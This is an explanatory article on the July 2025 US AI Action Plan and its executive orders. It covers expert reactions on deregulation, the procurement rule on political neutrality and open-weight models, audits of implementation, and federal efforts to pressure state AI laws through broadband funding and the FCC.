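# Expert reactions to the July 2025 US AI Action Plan

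## What did the White House publish in July 2025?

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* is a policy document on artificial intelligence (AI) that the White House published on 23 July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term as president. It contains about a hundred recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects including environmental permits, chip exports, apprenticeships and the testing of AI models for weapons risks. The plan is not a law. The three officials who signed it wrote that their objective was to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". On the same day, Trump signed three executive orders, which are binding instructions to federal agencies, and these made some of the recommendations mandatory.

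### How the plan came about

Trump commissioned the plan on 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, through Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan that served its stated policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

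On his first day, Trump had already revoked the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden, issued in October 2023 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The January order required the same three advisers to review every policy, regulation and directive that agencies had issued under Biden's order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy.

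The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting. It drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing. The plan was signed by Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, was the primary staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

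While they were writing, Congress fought over state AI laws. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the president's budget bill. It would have been a form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The House passed it, The Markup (2025) reported, but in the Senate its sponsor, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, faced opposition from members of his own party. Some thought their states had AI rules worth keeping, and some objected that the measure put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). The legal blog Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

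Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the moratorium would block state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She first agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened it to five years and exempted certain laws. Then, during an all-night voting session, she dropped the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to delete the moratorium entirely. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Kratsios and Sacks had both supported the moratorium, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Three weeks later they signed the AI Action Plan, which has its own passage on state laws.

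### Three pillars, and how many recommendations?

The plan has 30 short sections grouped under three "pillars." The first and longest, on innovation, covers deregulation, the political neutrality of AI systems, open models, worker training, scientific data, and the use of AI by civilian agencies and the military. The second, on infrastructure, covers faster permits for data centers, a bigger electricity grid, domestic chip factories, the electricians and technicians needed to build them, and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines exports of American AI to allies with tighter controls on what China can buy.

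Some measures in the AI Action Plan would tighten control. The plan recommends that the government explore location checks on advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether the chips have ended up in "countries of concern". It also calls for requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar molecules only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for enforcing that rule rather than relying on voluntary promises.

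Published counts of the plan's recommendations differ. The White House said there were "over 90", a figure repeated on launch day in notices such as the American National Standards Institute's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). A later audit, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), gives 103. That matches the number of bullet points under the "Recommended Policy Actions" headings in the full text, which is available in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents. The first pillar has 58, the second 29 and the third 16. One bullet, on national-security evaluations, appears twice word for word, so there are 102 distinct recommendations. Counting by agency gives about 125 to 150, because an action shared by several agencies can count once for each. Any estimate of the share of the plan that the government has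 carried out depends on which total is used.

### The wording on the disputed points

The opening section is titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". It first recommends that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back. It then recommends that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, work with all agencies to "identify, revise, or repeal" rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". These rules include formal regulations as well as guidance documents, memoranda, policy statements and agreements between agencies. The section also recommends reviewing all investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, began under the previous administration, and trying to modify or set aside past commission orders and settlements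 that "unduly burden AI innovation". The section does not name any specific regulation for repeal.

America's AI Action Plan says in one sentence that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but that the government should also "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". It does not define "burdensome" or "prudent", or list any states, laws or grant programs. The recommendation that follows is narrower. Agencies with discretion over AI-related funding should, as far as existing law allows, "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" and limit funds where a state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". This puts financial pressure on states but does not preempt their laws, so a state that accepts the loss of funding can keep its law. Another recommendation asks the Federal Communications Commission,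 the telecommunications regulator, only to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under a 1934 statute.

The AI Action Plan recommended new purchasing guidelines under which federal agencies would contract only with developers of frontier large language models (the most capable of the text-generating models behind chatbots) whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.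 The same section of the plan called for testing Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The passage on open models expresses more support than it commits anyone to provide. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes, so that anyone can run or modify it. The AI Action Plan gives three practical reasons to value these models: startups can use them without depending on a single supplier, companies and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academics need access to the weights for rigorous experiments. It also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The plan leaves the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer", but says the government should "create a supportive environment for open models". This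 support is mainly access to computing power, through a financial market where smaller buyers could get computing time without signing long contracts, and through more stable support for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that lends computing and data to researchers. None of the five recommended actions sets a condition on publishing weights.

### CAISI and the recommendations on testing

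The plan assigns much of its work on evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set up CAISI within NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce renamed it and revised its tasks on 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the plan, in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In the statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

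CAISI stayed inside NIST and became the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It would work through voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also wanted it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

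The plan built on that list. In the text that AGORA holds, 17 of the plan's 103 bullets mention CAISI. The central one has CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Others have it help write testing guidelines for federal agencies, hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year, assess Chinese and other adversary systems, and help recruit leading researchers into government. The plan attaches no budget to these tasks, does not require companies to hand over models, and does not define a failing result. It comes closest to regulation in suggesting that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI.

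The AI Action Plan's stated reasons for testing are cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities", and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They do not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. A separate section on research comes closer to that subject, saying that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The AI Action Plan recommends a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. The program would fund work on interpretability (how a model's internal workings produce its outputs), systems for controlling AI, and resistance to attack. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems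 are hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake.

### The three executive orders

An agency can ignore a recommendation but cannot properly ignore an executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines as a directive requiring executive-branch officials to take or stop some action. Most of the plan's bullets also lack the specific targets, actors and timelines that Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, observed in the July orders. The group said it was unclear how agencies would implement many of the plan's recommendations.

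An executive order can only work within existing law and use money that Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it. One of the three July orders revoked a Biden order on AI infrastructure issued about six months earlier. Each of the three also ends with a clause saying that outsiders have no right to enforce it in court.

That was Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, as well as the power lines, turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. The help includes:

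- loans, grants, tax incentives and other financial support, through an initiative that the Commerce Department must launch;
- sites on federal land, including leases on military bases;
- lighter environmental review. Agencies had ten days to list existing exemptions that could apply, and federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost will, by presumption, not trigger a review at all.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), puts the plan's recommendation on neutrality into effect. It allows agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids manipulating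 answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". As one example of the problem, Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders.

The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, with a large exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A vendor can therefore comply by disclosure, for instance by showing the government its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. OMB had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write guidance that would leave vendors room for different approaches and make exceptions for national security systems. Contracts that agencies sign after OMB issues the guidance must contain the principles. A vendor that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing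 its system. The order applies only to government purchases, and Trump wrote in it that Washington "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Order 14320, Federal Register, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must contain everything from chips and cloud services to data systems, models, security measures and finished applications, and comply with existing export controls. Packages that Commerce selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

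None of the three orders mentions state AI laws, open-weight models or CAISI. In July 2025, the administration had only the plan's recommendations on those subjects. Trump signed an order on state AI laws that December.

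## What did supporters and critics say about deregulation, political neutrality and open models?

Two accounts from the week after the AI Action Plan's release describe nearly opposite expert reactions. On 24 July, Iyer (2025) gathered sixteen public statements in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, for the website Tech Policy Press. Ten were mainly critical, five were favorable and one was mixed. Four days later, Frazier (2025) described "a fairly uniform, positive assessment" in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, and wrote that many observers had called the plan "not bad".

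Iyer and Frazier drew on different people. Iyer collected prepared statements, many of them from groups that campaign on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection or the environment. Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, read posts on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn in the hours after the release, then went to AI-related happy hours on Capitol Hill over several days. People who follow AI policy for a living were probably comparing the plan with what they had expected from this White House, while the campaign groups compared it with the protections they wanted. Both Iyer and Frazier quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Frazier quoted him calling the plan "cautiously promising". In the longer statement that Iyer printed, Carson welcomed the work on biosecurity and evaluations but called the targeting of state safeguards a "cause for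 concern".

The third collection, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), contains only praise. Its contributors range from Meta and IBM to American Beverage and the National Mining Association, which saw the plan as good news for coal plants. It quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation but omits the second half of Omaar's statement, which warned that Americans would need to see real improvements in their lives before they backed the plan. The three collections are useful as a record of the arguments, but none is a survey, so they can't show what share of experts supported the plan.

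### Deregulation

Patrick Hedger, policy director of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, supported deregulation, saying that the government should ask where it can help the private sector and otherwise get out of the way. He blamed the European Union's readiness to regulate for what he called its lack of a serious tech sector. TechNet, which represents technology executives, also praised the removal of regulatory barriers, and its chief executive, Linda Moore, thanked the administration for being willing to work with industry on best practices. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, quoted in the White House collection, welcomed the review of Federal Trade Commission cases, which he expected to quash legal theories that could slow new AI products.

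Omaar's support was conditional. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors new technology, and Omaar agreed that regulatory friction slows the development and use of AI. But Omaar thought public support would depend on results such as lower energy bills, better healthcare and faster disaster response. Omaar saw the plan's "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI tools with a regulator's cooperation, as a step toward those results if the sandboxes grew beyond pilots.

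Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, argued that AI developers are held back by a lack of training data, computing power and research talent, and that the plan did little about any of them. If that is right, repealing rules mostly helps companies that already have all three, which is why Garcia called the plan "a handout to already-entrenched, powerful tech companies". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) similarly called it "yet another gift to Big Tech" but did not explain how it would benefit those companies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, agreed that promoting innovation matters but objected that the White House had done it without measures to make developers address the harms their systems might cause.

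Most of these statements discussed regulation in general terms. To speed up data center construction, the plan specifically proposed exemptions from environmental review and lighter rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The White House did not begin asking the public which rules hinder AI more broadly until September 2025, according to the Wilson Center. On computing power, which Garcia had raised, the National AI Research Resource had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by August 2026. But the Wilson Center found no sign of the federal market for computing time that the plan had proposed for startups and academics, which was the measure with the most to offer small companies.

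Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the policy but warned that a future administration could easily undo many of these orders and actions, as Trump had undone Biden's. He said Congress therefore needed to legislate. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, also asked Congress to legislate.

Frazier had three doubts about whether the government could carry the plan out at all:

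- **Priorities.** An administration has only so much political capital and staff time, and it cannot push some 90 recommendations at once. He expected the infrastructure proposals to do best, because Congress already likes jobs and construction. The limits on funding for states, he thought, might meet resistance from Democratic governors and from Republicans who defend the powers of the states.
- **Agency capacity.** The plan has NIST revising its risk framework, evaluating Chinese models and writing standards for high-security data centers. Yet NIST had lost many staff, and a House proposal would have cut the Commerce Department's budget by 2.5 percent. Nor did the plan make clear who would coordinate the dozens of agencies involved.
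- **Public attention.** Most Americans ranked AI far below healthcare and the economy. Frazier thought the plan's survival might depend on that indifference, which job losses or a conspicuous failure could end, much as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power.

### Political neutrality

Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the main legal argument against the plan's purchasing rule in the statement that Iyer printed. Walsh argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive information, and that it usually also protects the choices of the people who shape what a model writes, because those choices are expressive. The government therefore cannot dictate which ideas a chatbot conveys to the public, just as it cannot dictate what a newspaper prints. It has more freedom as a customer, and an agency may choose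 to buy only models that meet its criteria. But it may not use its spending to punish a company for offering other customers a service that conveys ideas officials dislike.

The plan limits federal contracts to developers "who ensure that their systems are objective", according to the text that AGORA holds. Read literally, this covers everything a developer makes, so a company could lose a contract for an agency's writing tool because of its consumer chatbot. The executive order that Trump signed the same day is narrower. As published in the Federal Register, it applies the test to the model that the agency is buying.

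That wording answers much of Walsh's objection, but not a second one that EFF raised in a longer article. Government contracts are lucrative, and a company that changes a model to win one may well make the same change for all its other users. EFF also predicted that developers would abandon work on reducing racial and gender bias, which would make their models less accurate. That could happen even if the order is lawful, because it depends on how companies respond to money.

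Other critics disagreed about the constitutional risk. R Street's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* judged a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely, because neither the plan nor the order regulates how companies build or use models in general. It still objected that terms such as "top-down" and "bias" have no formal definition, so this and later administrations can interpret them as they like. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* saw serious First Amendment concerns and found it inconsistent for an otherwise anti-regulatory president to place a new and largely undefined burden on AI developers. Jain, at CDT, said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth".

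Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its dangers, replied in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that vendors could easily satisfy the neutrality principle through the order's disclosure option. He expected no practical change in what agencies bought. He did worry that a ban on interfering with models' politics might leave the administration with answers it disliked, because he argued that most models lean mildly to the center-left as a result of being trained on the same internet.

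Vendors can meet the ideological neutrality principle by publishing documents, but not the other principle, truth-seeking. Mowshowitz saw that officials could stretch truth-seeking, because the order's preamble lists "transgenderism" among the ideas it attributes to diversity programs. He quoted Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law. Arnold found the two principles fairly reasonable but said that applying the truthfulness test to that subject would be "a major overreach". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also found that the order gave companies "wiggle room", but worried about how officials might use the order. It asked whether, if a chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral, the government would threaten the company's contracts until it changed the model.

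The first detailed rules were mild. They came in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December that arrived three weeks after its deadline. An agency shopping for a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a summary document, or "card", describing the model, the system or the data;
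- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Large developers tend to have most of this already. If an agency thinks a particular use calls for it, the agency may ask for more information, including system prompts, content filters, the vendor's own tests for political bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. It also told them to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so they could end a contract if a vendor refused to fix a problem. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

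OMB also softened the neutrality principle by dropping the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the word "woke" appeared only in the order's title, and compared the guidance to how the government treats high-risk contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many contracts for other agencies, then spent much of 2026 working on a standard contract clause. Its June draft tightened the neutrality duty, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The reporter Will found in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft.

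GSA mostly gave way. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause, effective 19 October 2026, nearly eliminates the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. A contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make its model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. GSA also capped a vendor's cost for removing a noncompliant system at 25 percent of the affected purchase. The clause covers AI that the government buys and generally excludes tools that contractors use internally.

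But GSA kept considerable discretion. It may run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor fixed the problem. Mowshowitz was right that vendors would find the written duties easy to meet. The Brennan Center's worry is, if anything, better supported than in 2025, because an official who dislikes a chatbot's answers now needs less reason to suspend it.

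### Open models

The plan's support for open-weight models drew praise even from people who disliked much of the rest. Jain listed it among the plan's few "positive elements", and Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, commended the plan for prioritizing "open innovation". Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, told FedScoop that backing open models was the "right call" because they make it cheaper for new American developers to start up and spread American tools abroad.

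Policymakers in Washington had only recently come to support open models. Frazier wrote that, not long before, people had regarded closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, as the only safe way to advance the technology. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable open model. Members of Congress began to fear that it, or a variant of it, would become the default around the world, and they "pulled a 180" on American open models. Frazier cited no votes or bills for this, so it is best taken as a well-placed observer's impression. If he is right, though, the new support rested on competition with China, and the earlier questions about safety remained.

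Mowshowitz objected to one recommendation, that the Commerce Department help "drive adoption" of open models by small and medium-sized businesses, though he did not object to giving researchers more computing power. He argued that most small firms would be better off with closed models because those models are better. He also argued that China was much more competitive in open models than in closed ones, so a firm that officials steered away from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic might later switch to DeepSeek or to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Finally, he said the White House could not ensure that open models stayed "founded on American values", a goal of the plan, because anyone who downloads a model can alter it.

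By late 2026 the first of these objections had weakened somewhat. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found that the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index in September were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimated that open models lagged by about four months and that either kind could do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. A small business with ordinary tasks may therefore give up little by using an open model. It may also save money, since Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less. The savings are smaller for the best models. Mozilla found that the top open model cost 60 percent as much as the top closed one.

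Mowshowitz's worry about China looks stronger now than when he raised it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. American companies are releasing open models too, including Thinking Machines, a startup founded by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores, and on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The lag depends on what one measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China trailed by six to 12 months in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams,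 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

China's success has also revived the argument over openness that DeepSeek had seemed to settle. Dean Ball, the plan's primary drafter, now works at OpenAI. After Kimi K3 appeared, he posted that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reported. His post is far less enthusiastic about open models than the plan was, though it is not quite a reversal, because the plan never proposed that they dominate. Over the summer Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

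OMB does not require federal agencies to apply its neutrality rules to models they obtain under a free open-source license, though it expects them to check such models before use. GSA's contract clause is stricter. It exempts a main contractor from passing the rules on foreign control down the supply chain when the product contains a "fully open" model, but not when the developer has published only the weights. For a model to count as fully open, its developer must also publish the code and training data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Few prominent models are likely to qualify. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. In a comment on the draft clause, Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, had urged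 GSA to take another approach: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

### How much had the government done by August 2026?

The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026 and sorted them into four groups. It gave credit only for progress it could verify.

| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
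| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The first two groups make up 59 percent of the plan, which supports the Wilson Center's conclusion that a majority of the recommendations had made progress. But an "administrative output" is typically something like a guidance document, a request for information or a new task force, so an agency can complete a recommendation before anybody outside government notices a difference. The last group may also include work that agencies have done out of public view. The Wilson Center is a fairly sympathetic judge, and it attributed slow progress on infrastructure mainly to how hard it has become to build anything in America.

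The details only partly support Frazier's doubt about priorities. The government did act early on infrastructure, as he expected. It had chosen federal sites for data centers and put two projects through a faster permitting process, although the Wilson Center found no completed data centers or new electricity supply that it could credit to the plan. But the government also acted on the contested measures against state AI laws, with an executive order in December 2025 and a Justice Department task force a month later.

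The evidence on agency capacity is stronger, though indirect. Progress was weakest on recommendations that depended on money from Congress, construction, or sustained coordination between agencies. The export program had attracted 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any winning packages. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. NIST, however, did better than Frazier had feared, publishing evaluations of several Chinese models and a draft standard on data-center security. The Wilson Center did not measure staffing, so its audit cannot show how many of the delays came from understaffing. It also did not examine public opinion, so the audit did not test Frazier's third doubt.

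## Could the plan stop states from regulating AI?

The plan could not cancel any state law. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized can do that. The plan relied instead on pressure from agencies that award AI-related funding and from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Several critics thought this pressure would stop states from legislating. In the statements Iyer collected, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the president was acting "beyond any statute passed by Congress". Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, called the plan a "zombie AI moratorium" that would strip away safeguards against driverless cars and deepfaked revenge porn. The comparison fits the Senate's version of the moratorium better than the House's. The House passed an outright ten-year ban, but the version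 the Senate struck out used federal broadband grants as leverage over states, and the plan also relied on money.

Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports objected that nobody could tell which state laws counted as burdensome or which federal funds were at stake. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget, in *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, that he thought the vagueness was deliberate and expected it to leave both states and technology companies in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty". A company deciding whether to redesign a product for one state's law would have to guess whether the state might drop that law to keep a grant. In *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*, the libertarian Reason Foundation also noted how much discretion agencies would get, and suggested that universities in disfavored states could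 lose National Science Foundation money for AI research.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), found the same passage mostly reassuring. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the rejection of a blanket ban on state regulation. He could not identify any significant source of "AI-related" federal funding to states, so he thought the federal government would have to offer new money before it could threaten to withdraw it. He also thought it sensible to withhold a grant where a state's rules would actually make the grant less effective.

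Bullock and the critics disagreed partly about what "AI-related" funding meant. States had little to lose if it meant money for AI projects, but a great deal if it covered any program in which someone uses AI. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about the state laws, saying that everything depended on what "burdensome" came to mean. Cara Labrador of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, accepted that avoiding conflicting state rules was a legitimate goal. But Labrador wanted federal safeguards to accompany any limit on states, and opposed cutting their funds for filling a gap that Washington had left.

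### How a state could lose a grant

The administration adopted a much broader definition within five months. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups, and that Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false answers. He directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and to deny states with laws on the list part of their federal broadband money.

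That money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, withdrew its approval for states to spend the money on anything except building networks. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) reports that this left an estimated $21 billion or more in "non-deployment" funds. Bullock had been right in July that there was little AI money to withhold, but this did not protect states once the White House turned to broadband money.

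The order also loosened the test. The plan would have an agency limit funding only if a state's AI rules might hinder the effectiveness of that award, while under the order it is enough for a state law to conflict with the policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the only state law that Trump singled out in the order, shows how the process would work. Colorado would lose its non-deployment money only after these steps:

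1. Commerce publishes its evaluation and lists the act as onerous. Colorado could challenge the listing in court, but a judge might find the case premature because the state has not yet lost anything.
2. NTIA issues a policy notice that makes listed states ineligible "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Colorado would now have a stronger case. It could argue that Congress gave NTIA power to decide what broadband money may buy, and never told it to judge a state's AI laws.
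3. Colorado asks to spend its share and NTIA refuses. A court could suspend the refusal while it considers whether Congress authorized the condition, whether Colorado had clear notice of it when it accepted the money, and whether the condition is related to the purpose of the grant.

The order seems written to address the last of these questions. It requires the policy notice to explain how a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. The government could use that explanation to argue that AI laws and broadband grants are related. A judge might still find the link weak, since a law about bias in hiring software does little to hinder broadband construction.

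For other discretionary grants, the order directs agencies to consider whether they can require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The state could keep the law, but it would have no effect for several years.

Commerce missed the 11 March 2026 deadline for even the first two steps, its list and its broadband conditions. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that it had neither completed nor announced them. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that NTIA said it needed more time to review comments. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that states were still waiting in late September for guidance on up to $21 billion, and that senators from both parties had written to demand the guidance. States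 without any AI laws were waiting too, so the delay does not show that the administration has punished states for their AI laws.

The threat may still influence states. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street, told Fierce Network that states would probably press the government to define "onerous", but that some might not fight so they could get the money quickly. Bullock thought funding was the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, especially in Republican states. He quoted an earlier argument by Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it.

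### Does the FCC have the power?

The FCC regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, and it can override some state laws. Section 253 of the Communications Act of 1934 bars state laws that prohibit a company from providing a "telecommunications service" or have that effect. FCC chairman Brendan Carr relied on this section when he suggested in September 2025 that the agency might act against "heavy handed" state AI laws. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that experts doubted the agency could do so.

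Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* gives the most detailed reasons for that doubt. Carr described section 253 as protecting "modern infrastructure", but the section doesn't use those words and protects telecommunications services, such as ordinary telephone service. Federal law has a separate category, "information services", for services that generate, store or process information. An agency can override state rules only on subjects it can regulate itself, and the FCC has little power over information services.

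The FCC had also helped weaken its own case. During Trump's first term, it classified broadband as an information service to end net neutrality, the rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A federal appeals court later held that this classification is correct. If the FCC has so little authority over broadband connections, it is hard to see how it could have more over the chatbots people use on them.

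Courts sometimes let the FCC regulate matters closely connected to a service under its authority. But Public Knowledge pointed to a case in which the FCC tried to require copy protection in television sets, and a court refused to extend this power to what happens before or after a transmission.

Bullock reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. He thought section 253 was unlikely to support especially broad preemption, and he expected that an attempt would require public notice and comment and then face lawsuits from states. The FCC might more plausibly use the section against a narrow target, such as a state law barring telephone companies from using AI to run their networks, but few of the disputed laws do anything like that.

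The FCC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into whether state limits on AI effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications. An inquiry only collects comments. Some industry commenters urged the agency to read section 253 broadly, PYMNTS reported. A bipartisan group of 23 state attorneys general replied that the FCC had no such authority, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. The privacy group EPIC and two other organizations filed a similar objection (EPIC, 2026).

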